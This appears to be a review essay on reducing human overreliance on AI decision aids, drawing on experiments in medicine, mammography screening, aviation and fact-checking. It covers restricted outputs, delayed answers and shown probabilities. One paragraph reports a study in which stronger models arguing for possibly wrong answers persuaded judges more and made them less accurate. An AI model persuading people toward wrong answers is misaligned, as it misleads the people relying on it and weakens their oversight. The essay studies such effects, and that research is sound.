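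Tian and colleagues' results suggest that people do pick up the hidden answer. When participants' first decision differed from the model's, those who saw its prediction switched to it 41% of the time, and those who saw only the evidence did so 39% of the time. Some of the second group would have switched just by thinking again, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without help to show how many. The guided conversation offers a rough comparison, with a switch rate of only 24%, but it too sometimes included arguments for the model's answer. Still, the evidence display seems to have conveyed the prediction almost as well as printing it.

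The evidence can still be useful, because a tool that revealed nothing about the answer could not help anyone find it. The evidence group probably did better than people working alone because the evidence pointed them toward an answer, which also left them open to being misled. People need to follow good evidence more readily than bad, and a bare verdict gives them little way to tell the two apart. In the logic experiment, people did better with the question than with the explanation, even though the explanation stated the conclusion. If questions worked only by hinting at the answer, stating it should have worked at least as well, so being asked must have added something, such as a few seconds of thought.

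Balancing the evidence, as Recchia and colleagues did, hides the tool's opinion better, because a reader who gets one argument for each answer cannot infer the verdict by counting. But equal space can make a weak answer look as strong as a good one, and the AI still writes both arguments. Recchia and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who had a model argue for a single answer that might be wrong. Stronger models persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. Showing only one side of the evidence may therefore become more dangerous as models become more articulate.

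Questions can also mislead by containing a false premise. Fischer and colleagues found that a few of their generated questions referred to measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A clinician who is asked how a low haemoglobin level affects the choice of treatment may think about the treatment and never check the level. A direct statement that the level is low would be easier to recognise as a claim to verify.

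Requiring people to state a reason may do little unless someone or something examines that reason. Defenders of these designs can reply that nobody has to state a reason to accept a verdict. But in Tian and colleagues' experiment, participants in every AI group had to tick the features that supported their first decision, and those who then saw the prediction still gave its wrong answer 67% of the time. Stating a reason did not stop them from abandoning it. The guided conversation, which questioned participants' reasons, reduced the 67% figure.

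A person can copy a reason as easily as a conclusion. For example, someone asked to justify rejecting the video-game argument could repeat the point already made in the question. A stricter rule would require a reason the tool has not supplied, such as a finding from the doctor's own examination. This would be harder to satisfy by copying and would give a colleague reviewing the case something to check. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

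### The effort required, and who benefits from it

People generally dislike the extra work. Of the 102 participants who compared the guided conversation with an ordinary recommendation, 75 preferred the recommendation and 22 preferred the conversation. Those who preferred the conversation said it made them think for themselves and left them in control. Others found it confusing or said it made them doubt their answers. Participants who used the conversation also rated the effort higher than any other group did. They showed no significant improvement when they later judged houses without help, so the extra effort is hard to justify as training.

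The time required varies greatly. Le and colleagues' evidence display added no time, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on each question. A doctor who spent that long questioning a chatbot about each of 30 patients would need three and a half hours. Doctors would presumably be faster than laypeople working on Lojban grammar, but few clinics could spare even a third of that time. Danry and Maes, two of the researchers behind the logic experiment, raise similar concerns in *Augmenting Intuition* (2026). They describe prompts for reflection as effective but "effortful", and add that the prompts interrupt people's work and don't directly improve the intuitions behind most judgements.

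Asking questions only when they seem worthwhile would save time. Tian and colleagues suggest that software could decide whether to start a conversation based on the stakes, the time available and the confidence of both the person and the model. But if a tool asked questions only when it disagreed, a doctor would soon learn to read a question as "you are probably wrong" and, as with flags, silence as approval. Asking about some randomly chosen cases as well would make questions a less reliable sign of disagreement, but would also cause some needless interruptions.

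Questions also help some people more than others. In the house-price experiment, the guided conversation significantly reduced overreliance among people who were at least somewhat familiar with the property market, but not among those who knew little about it. It also helped people with a university degree, but not those without one, and it helped people who described themselves as very familiar with AI. These comparisons rely partly on self-ratings and small groups. Only 93 people called themselves very familiar with AI, or about 23 in each version of the experiment. This group was less accurate than other participants when working alone, so it had more room to improve.

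The spine specialists instead expected questions to help novices more than experts. Both could be right if a question helps people who know enough to answer it but would not have thought to ask it. Someone who knows nothing about house prices cannot say how much a third bedroom should matter, and a spine surgeon does not need a reminder to ask about earlier operations. If so, one set of questions is unlikely to suit everyone in a hospital. The specialists in Fischer and colleagues' study wanted questions about factors outside their standard reasoning, and a designer would have to identify those factors separately for each group of users.

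Knowledge may also explain why some earlier experiments found that people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one of these experiments (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions could have caused both the long conversations and the mistakes, but the pattern would also arise if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People who work this way gain nothing from questioning the model, and their advantage shrinks as models can correctly answer more of the questions people already know.

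In the fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to read the documents. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be the least likely to open an optional evidence panel, and so benefit least from it.

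## Mammography software that answers only after the reader has looked

Another way to stop people copying a tool's answer is to show it unchanged but later. This has long been tried in breast-cancer screening. Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) a week, and most show no sign of cancer. Software that marks suspicious areas can catch a tumour they missed, but it can also draw their attention to harmless spots or reassure them about a breast it leaves unmarked.

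### Marks on the image and scores behind a click

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, searches a mammogram for areas that look like cancer. Traditional CAD displays its marks, called prompts, on the image, usually after the reader's first look. Dutch researchers built a version that showed nothing until the reader clicked on a spot. If the software had found something there, it outlined the area and scored how malignant it looked, but kept its marks elsewhere hidden.

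A prompt helps a reader who never noticed a tumour, while a score on request helps one who noticed something but cannot decide whether it matters. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, argued that misjudging a tumour is more common than overlooking it, since radiologists often dismiss cancers even when prompts mark them.

They asked four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms to examine 120 cases, once with the clickable scores and once without. Forty cases contained a tumour that the original screening had missed. At the low false-alarm rates that screening requires, readers located 34.8% of the tumours with the scores and 25.1% without. The radiologists improved much less than the others, from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the scores.

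Of the 587 regions the software could outline, only 41 contained a tumour. Readers never clicked on half of the others, so they never saw those false alarms. But the software also did not show them tumours they overlooked. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 regions with a tumour. The average was 6.5 for the radiologists, who clicked less.

That study compared scores on request with no software. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared them with prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, 80 of them with cancer. On a measure of how many tumours they located at low false-alarm rates, the readers averaged 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with scores on request, a significant difference. Prompts made no difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than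 prompts* reports that readers found 84% of the cancers with prompts and 91% with scores on request, but it does not give the false-alarm rate for either figure.

Both versions let readers look first, since readers in the prompted sessions also recorded their findings before the marks appeared. The result therefore does not show that delay works. The prompts were bare outlines, whereas a click returned an outline and a score. Because the better display both showed fewer marks and added a score, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of hiding false alarms from the benefit of the score.

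### What screening software shows now

Both Dutch studies tested older CAD software, which AI based on deep learning has since overtaken. The older software did well in laboratories but badly in clinics, where, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, it led to more recalls for further tests, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers.

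Current systems do more than mark images. Some sort examinations by risk, so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest. Others replace one of the two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second reader with Google's system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. Many systems still display marks, now with scores. Whether to show them immediately or on request is again an open question, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that a research group is running reader studies on it.

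Wrong output from a system that answers at once can mislead even experienced radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* using BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for grading a mammogram from normal to highly suspicious. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the correct category significantly less often when the suggested one was wrong. A BI-RADS category is close to a verdict because each one corresponds to a recommended next step.

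An AI tool can do as much harm by failing to mark a cancer as by assigning the wrong category. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, median sensitivity (the share of cancers readers caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less intently. The missed cancers are omission errors, like those the students in the flight simulator made when their monitoring aid gave no alert.

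Surprisingly, the same readers did better with the tool on cancer-free cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided. In one such case, the marks had scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. However, everyone read the cases unaided first, so a general tendency to recall fewer women in the second round would also produce both results.

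### An alert that waits for the radiologist

Samulski and colleagues had suggested catching overlooked tumours by displaying the most suspicious unclicked regions once the reader had finished. A German product called Vara now does something similar. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert outlines the area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The company calls this a safety net. It is a decide-first design, meaning an interface that shows the AI's output only after the person has recorded a judgement.

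*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of the software's use at 12 German screening sites. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a group discussed it if either radiologist found it suspicious. At least one of the two used the AI software for 260,739 women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

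The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the first group as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal and so saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. They led to about 1.7 recalls without cancer for every cancer found, compared with 5.9 in the group as a whole.

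Eisemann and colleagues say these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because an accepted alert means one radiologist changed an assessment, and the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same women. But radiologists plainly accepted some alerts and dismissed others.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
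| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the AI software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not differ significantly. The recall result depends on the adjustment, since without it the AI group had clearly more recalls.

It was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the software. Besides providing the safety net, the software tags the examinations that look least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists can see the tags in the worklist before they open an image. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This moved cancers into the comparison group and meant that many of the examinations most likely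 to need the safety net were read without it.

The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, based on who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Several alternative analyses gave similar results. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found a difference of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. A randomised trial would have avoided this bias.

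Detecting the extra cancers may also benefit women less than it appears. The increase was one cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings.

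PRAIM provides good evidence that an alert shown after radiologists have read a mammogram can find cancers they dismissed. No group saw the same alert at the start, so the study provides no evidence that the delay made the alert more effective. Eisemann and colleagues write that the design limits automation bias, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The same answer, shown later

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) came closer to testing delay by itself. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

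Some participants saw this output at once, in some cases with a note on the AI's confidence. Others saw it only after making their own choice, clicking a button to request it, or waiting 30 seconds with a message that the AI was processing the image. The suggestion and explanation were the same in all three delayed versions. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | All questions | AI wrong | AI right |
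|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| AI shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| AI delayed | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Delaying the AI's answer, without changing its content, raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, though accuracy was still far below the 49% people achieved with no AI. The delay also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, so the gain was 3.8 times the loss. With this AI, the gain has to be more than 3 times the loss to raise overall accuracy, so the delay helped only slightly. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would have clearly lowered overall accuracy.

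On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, accuracy rose with delay from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong but fell by nearly as much when it was right. Overall accuracy was 33% with delay and 35% without. Neither overall difference was significant.

The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly. Making people commit to an answer may therefore help little more than making them wait, but with roughly 44 people per design, the experiment could have missed a real difference. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The delays improved performance on the whole task significantly only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

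Doctors have less to gain from answering before they see the AI's analysis when the AI is strong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they saw its analysis second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

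The AI's answers scored at least as well as either group's, so the trial mostly measured the disadvantage of delay when the tool is right. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong answers, and they don't report accuracy separately for cases the AI got wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

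When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat, which also sometimes influenced the AI's answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a mistaken doctor more confident. Vara's image software avoids this problem because it scores the mammogram without access to the radiologist's assessment. A chatbot could do the same if it produced its analysis before receiving the doctor's.

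### A judgement made two weeks earlier

An earlier judgement may protect people from overreliance only if they can still see it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. They saw that estimate while making their second one, so this was not a decide-first design.

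The second estimates were closer to the truth on average. But the experts moved from the correct side to the wrong side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, in 38 of 560 judgements where the AI was wrong, and moved the other way with the AI's help in 29. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart. No group repeated the task without AI to measure this.

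In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have seen. Averaging two estimates is often sensible, though, and here it reduced the typical error. More worryingly, the AI's estimate still influenced the experts when it was worse than their own, although less strongly. With a ten-second countdown, the AI's weight rose to 0.48. Harmful changes became no more frequent, but the estimates they produced were off by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

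### Whether delay explains the gains from restricted content

If a 30-second wait can reduce overreliance, some of the benefit credited to restricting outputs may come from the extra time people spend. Delay cannot explain all of the benefit, because several experiments kept the timing the same. In the crisis-hotline experiment, the flag and the instruction both came with the call summary. In Tian and colleagues' house-price experiment, everyone in the AI groups decided before seeing the AI's output, and giving them questions instead of a verdict still reduced overreliance.

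But those questions also took more effort to answer, so some of the reduction may still be due to longer thought. A cleaner experiment would have four groups, with a full or a restricted output shown either immediately or after a decision. None of the studies described here used this design. Until one does, the fairest comparison for a restricted output is the full output shown late, which is usually easier to build than a restricted one.

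Delay and restriction also fail in different ways. Delay depends on the person being able to form a reasonable answer first, which a novice may not be able to do. Restriction can still help a novice if the output includes useful evidence, but it withholds the answer even from an expert who would have judged it well.

How delaying the AI's output affects omission errors, such as missed tumours, depends on what triggers the output. Software that responds only when the radiologist clicks on a suspicious area cannot help with a tumour the radiologist didn't notice. An alert can catch the missed tumour if it appears whenever the radiologist marks a mammogram as normal but the AI has detected a tumour. However, a radiologist who expects the alert may examine the mammogram less carefully.

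PRAIM allows a rough check on whether early "normal" tags lead radiologists to miss cancers, because the software computed the tags for every woman but showed them only to radiologists using it. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged women in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16. The difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.06 by a rough calculation), and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists also recalled tagged women slightly more often in the AI group, which does not suggest that the tags made them careless. Even a loss of 16 cancers would be small compared with the 204 found after radiologists accepted the software's alerts.

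Delaying the software's answer need not add much reading time. In Samulski and colleagues' study, the clickable scores added less than three seconds per case. In PRAIM, the median examination took 99 seconds with a safety-net alert and 30 seconds with neither an alert nor a tag, but alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, so the extra time averaged roughly half a second per woman screened.

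A decide-first design cannot save much time either, because the person must do the whole task before the AI contributes. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues calculate that leaving these unread would cut the reading workload by 56.7%. That saving depends on showing the AI's judgement first, so a screening programme short of radiologists has a strong reason to use the early tags even if it values the late alerts more.

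## Probabilities with their inputs shown

Another remedy changes the content of an answer rather than its timing. The tool gives a probability and shows the measurements behind it, such as "sepsis 70%, based mainly on lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate". Supporters usually claim that a probability is safer than a verdict because it admits doubt, and that seeing the inputs lets people catch the tool's mistakes. Either claim could be true without the other. A doctor might use a probability sensibly without seeing the inputs, or might study every input and still miss the error. Experiments give mixed support for the claim about probabilities and very little for the claim about inputs, except where checking is easy.

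### Calibration and thresholds

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. If it gives 200 patients a 70% probability of sepsis, about 140 of them should have it. If only 100 do, the tool is overconfident, and a doctor who believes the 70% will overestimate the danger.

A developer with records of past cases can correct this without changing the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did so for a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked GPT-4o whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and computed a raw score from the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false". They then sorted the statements into 200 groups by score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. If the statements in a group scored about 95% but only 80% of them were true, participants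 would see 80%.

Calibration doesn't guarantee much by itself. In that database 65.4% of the statements were true, so a tool that printed 65.4% beside every one would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A tool can also lose its calibration in a new setting. Suppose a sepsis tool is calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have sepsis, then adopted by a hospital where only 5% do. If sepsis looks the same in both places, a patient shown a 70% risk in the second hospital would have a risk of about 33%. Because calibration is an average, a tool can also be calibrated over all patients while overestimating the risk for everyone over 80.

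Even a well-calibrated probability has to end in a decision, and that requires a threshold. Let M be the harm of missing a disease and F the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. Treating is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M).

If missing sepsis is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, the threshold for treatment is 1/11, or about 9%. The woman's 70% probability is so far above it that the number amounts to an instruction to treat her. To bring her below 9%, her doctor would need a finding about 23 times as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it. For a patient at 15%, a finding less than twice as common would be enough. A probability therefore leaves the decision open mainly when it is close to the threshold. Otherwise, it works much like a recommendation for anyone who knows how much worse one error is than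 the other.

One advantage of a probability over a verdict is that the doctor can apply a different threshold to a patient who is allergic to the usual antibiotic. That advantage disappears if the hospital sets a single cut-off for everyone or the software colours every number above 30% red.

### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change

The best evidence for showing probabilities comes from aviation. Sarter had already found that a faulty icing aid did more harm when it gave commands than when it reported where the ice was. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a later study in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its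 confidence. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe the display as showing both the current level and its recent trend.

Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This makes sense, because a pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy has to trust it equally in every case. An aid that is right 70% of the time might be right 95% of the time in half of its cases and 45% in the rest. A pilot who has just pushed the nose down and sees the confidence fall also has a reason to consider that the ice may be on the tail after all.

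But McGuirl and Sarter added confidence to the aid's advice without removing anything, so their experiment supports showing a probability beside a verdict but does not test replacing the verdict with a probability. Pilots may also resist having to judge a tool's reliability during an emergency. In the preliminary feedback study *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, pilots who tried two prototypes for choosing an alternative airport demanded guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to adjust their trust in one.

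### Accurate probabilities that radiologists misused

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that gave experts probabilities without a verdict. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely each condition was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probabilities, then scored their answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

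The AI used only the X-ray, without the clinical history, and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they had the clinical history.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. They also did worse with it if they had been confident, before seeing its estimate, that the condition was absent. A person who uses extra information correctly should never do worse for having it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own.

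Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as an independent second opinion although both had examined the same image. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow raises her estimate to 50%. In odds, she has gone from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. The AI's estimate is also 50%. If that estimate rests only on the same shadow, she should stay at 50%. If she counts the shadow again, she multiplies the odds by four a second time and reaches 80%. With the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated radiologists gave the AI (0.26, where 1 would be full weight), she reaches about 59%. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double-counting, but it also loses most of the benefit when the AI has detected something she missed.

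In about a quarter of the assessments, a radiologist who made the double-counting mistake would still have adjusted their estimate in the right direction and not too far. In those assessments, the AI brought estimates 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' answer. In the other three-quarters, it moved them 3 to 4 points further away. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse the same mistake mathematically and conclude that the overlap between the person's information and the AI's helps determine whether advice improves or impairs decisions.

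Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given how these radiologists behaved, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's probability, and few to a radiologist who does. Their method assumes that a designer can let the AI decide some cases alone, which few hospitals would accept. Where a person must make every decision, the results still support hiding the AI's probabilities when they are in the middle range.

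The radiologists in the experiment had fifty practice examples with the AI's output but little chance to learn from working with it. Radiologists who give a tool too little weight in a short experiment may rely on it too much after two years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. That could be learning or complacency, since we can't tell from agreement alone whether the flags were right. Patient mortality did not change.

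None of these studies compared a model's probability with the same model's verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report that Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) came close, and found that a two-way signal, in effect a recommendation, led to better decisions than the full probability. The people in that study had no information that the AI lacked, so any departure from a good tool's advice was likely to be a mistake. A probability is more useful to someone who can combine it with information of their own, as the radiologists could with the clinical history.

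### Inputs that did not expose the error

People might catch a misleading probability if they could see how the tool arrived at it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea with a very simple model. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that multiplied features such as floor area and number of bathrooms by fixed amounts and added up the results. The formula used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the features and multipliers, and others saw the same prediction with the formula hidden. Everyone could see the details of the apartment itself.

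People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood the formula, but they did not follow the model's good predictions more closely. They were also worse than people who saw only the output at noticing and correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the reason. Someone working out how three bathrooms add to the price may not notice that three bathrooms are odd for a one-bedroom apartment.

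The formula was also working as designed, and every multiplication was correct. The mistake was applying it to an apartment unlike the ones used to train it, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that. To notice the mistake, a person had to use ordinary knowledge of apartments, which the display did not prompt them to do.

Doctors have fared little better with explanations drawn on images. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They judged two cases without AI, and later six with an AI's estimates, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia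 as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the AI.

| Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI | Estimate only | Estimate and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the maps highlighted features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw that the AI was relying on bones to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to discard its estimate. But a heat map highlights part of an X-ray without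 naming the feature, so the clinician has to work out what the AI may have found there and whether it matters.

These figures also bear on whether showing a probability is safe. The AI gave a likelihood for each diagnosis and recommended no treatment, yet the biased models lost clinicians about four times as many points as the standard model gained them. With estimates alone, clinicians would benefit overall only if the standard model handled more than about 80% of their cases. The flight-simulator and icing experiments gave similar figures for aids that stated directions or diagnoses outright.

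A heat map also seems to add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### Inputs that people can check

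Explanations from language models carry an additional risk because they are fluent whether or not they are true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help and varied what came with its answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers, and so did explanations that contradicted themselves.

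Unlike the apartment formula and the heat maps, the sources and the contradictions give readers a way to check the answer. Readers can open a source and compare it with the answer, and they need no expertise to see that something is wrong when two sentences cannot both be true. In both cases the error is visible in what the tool displays, so finding it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. Readers can't check an explanation that merely sounds reasonable in this way, so they tend to treat it as one more reason to agree.

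Showing the sepsis tool's inputs could help or mislead a doctor. Suppose a nurse types a lactate of 31 mmol/L instead of 3.1. A doctor who sees "sepsis 97%, based mainly on lactate 31" will probably notice, because the figure is extremely high and the laboratory report is a click away. The doctor could not spot the error from "97%" alone. Now suppose the lactate is correct but the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate without infection. The lactate looks normal for a patient with sepsis, the tool has no data on the seizure, and the display makes the tool's conclusion more convincing. Listing inputs helps people catch wrong data much more than it helps them catch missing data or a bad model.

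This suggests showing raw values with their units and times, and highlighting unusual ones, before showing weights or heat maps. A short list is easier to check than a long one. Even then, as in the capsule experiment, some people will look at a reading without taking it in.

Leaving out part of an explanation may make people do more of the checking themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which supply some of the reasoning and leave the user to complete it. People overrelied less on the AI with partial explanations than with full ones. Like the questions in the logic experiment, partial explanations probably help only people who know enough to complete the reasoning.

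### The cost of hiding a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky make the best quantitative case against withholding both probabilities and their inputs, even if people misuse the probabilities and overlook errors in the inputs. They measured how accurately people decide after seeing each possible AI probability, used the results to predict which probabilities a designer should disclose, and then tested the predictions on new people.

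In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw the AI's calibrated probability, could search the web, and earned money for accuracy. They were generally more accurate when the AI's probability was near either end of the scale than when it was near the middle. They were right about 73% of the time when it was 24%, 62% when it was 50%, and about 79% when it was 81%.

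As long as the curve bends upwards, merging different probabilities into a single message always makes people less accurate. For example, if people see that one statement has a probability of 24% and another 81%, their average accuracy is about 76%. If the tool merges the two, it can truthfully report only the average probability, about 52%, and people shown that figure are right about 63% of the time. Hiding the AI's output altogether is the extreme case, since people then know only that 65.4% of all statements are true.

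In the second stage, 2,000 people judged statements under several arrangements.

| Who decides, and what they see | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person, no AI probability | 68.9% |
| Person, exact AI probability | 72.3% |
| Person, one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where it is confident, otherwise a person with no AI probability | 74.7% |
| AI where it is confident, otherwise a person with the exact probability | 74.9% |

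Withholding the probability lowered people's accuracy by about 3.5 points. They spent around four seconds longer on each statement, but the extra effort improved their own judgement very little. Their main fault was relying on the AI too little. They would have done better to copy the AI's probability whenever it was above 69% or below 33%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. For example, 29% of the statements that participants marked as certainly false were true.

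Hiding the output sacrifices more accuracy as models improve. Using the same curve, the researchers estimate that people who saw probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access, would be right 83.0% of the time. That is about 14 percentage points higher than for people with no AI, but below the model's own 86.4%.

The radiology results conflict with the fact-checking results mainly on middling probabilities, which did harm in radiology and helped little in fact-checking. When the AI decided the confident fact-checking cases, disclosing its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists and their AI looked at the same image. In fact-checking there was less evidence to count twice, because people searched the web while GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training. The three-level display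 also suggests that a tool can drop the decimals, and much of the detail in the middle, with almost no loss, as long as it still shows when the AI is confident.

The experiment does not establish that a probability works better than a verdict. Every message was a number, because the researchers wanted to avoid effects of wording, and their theory assumes that wording makes no difference. The participants were also laypeople who risked only a small bonus by disagreeing with the AI, whereas a doctor who overrules a tool and loses a patient may face an inquiry.

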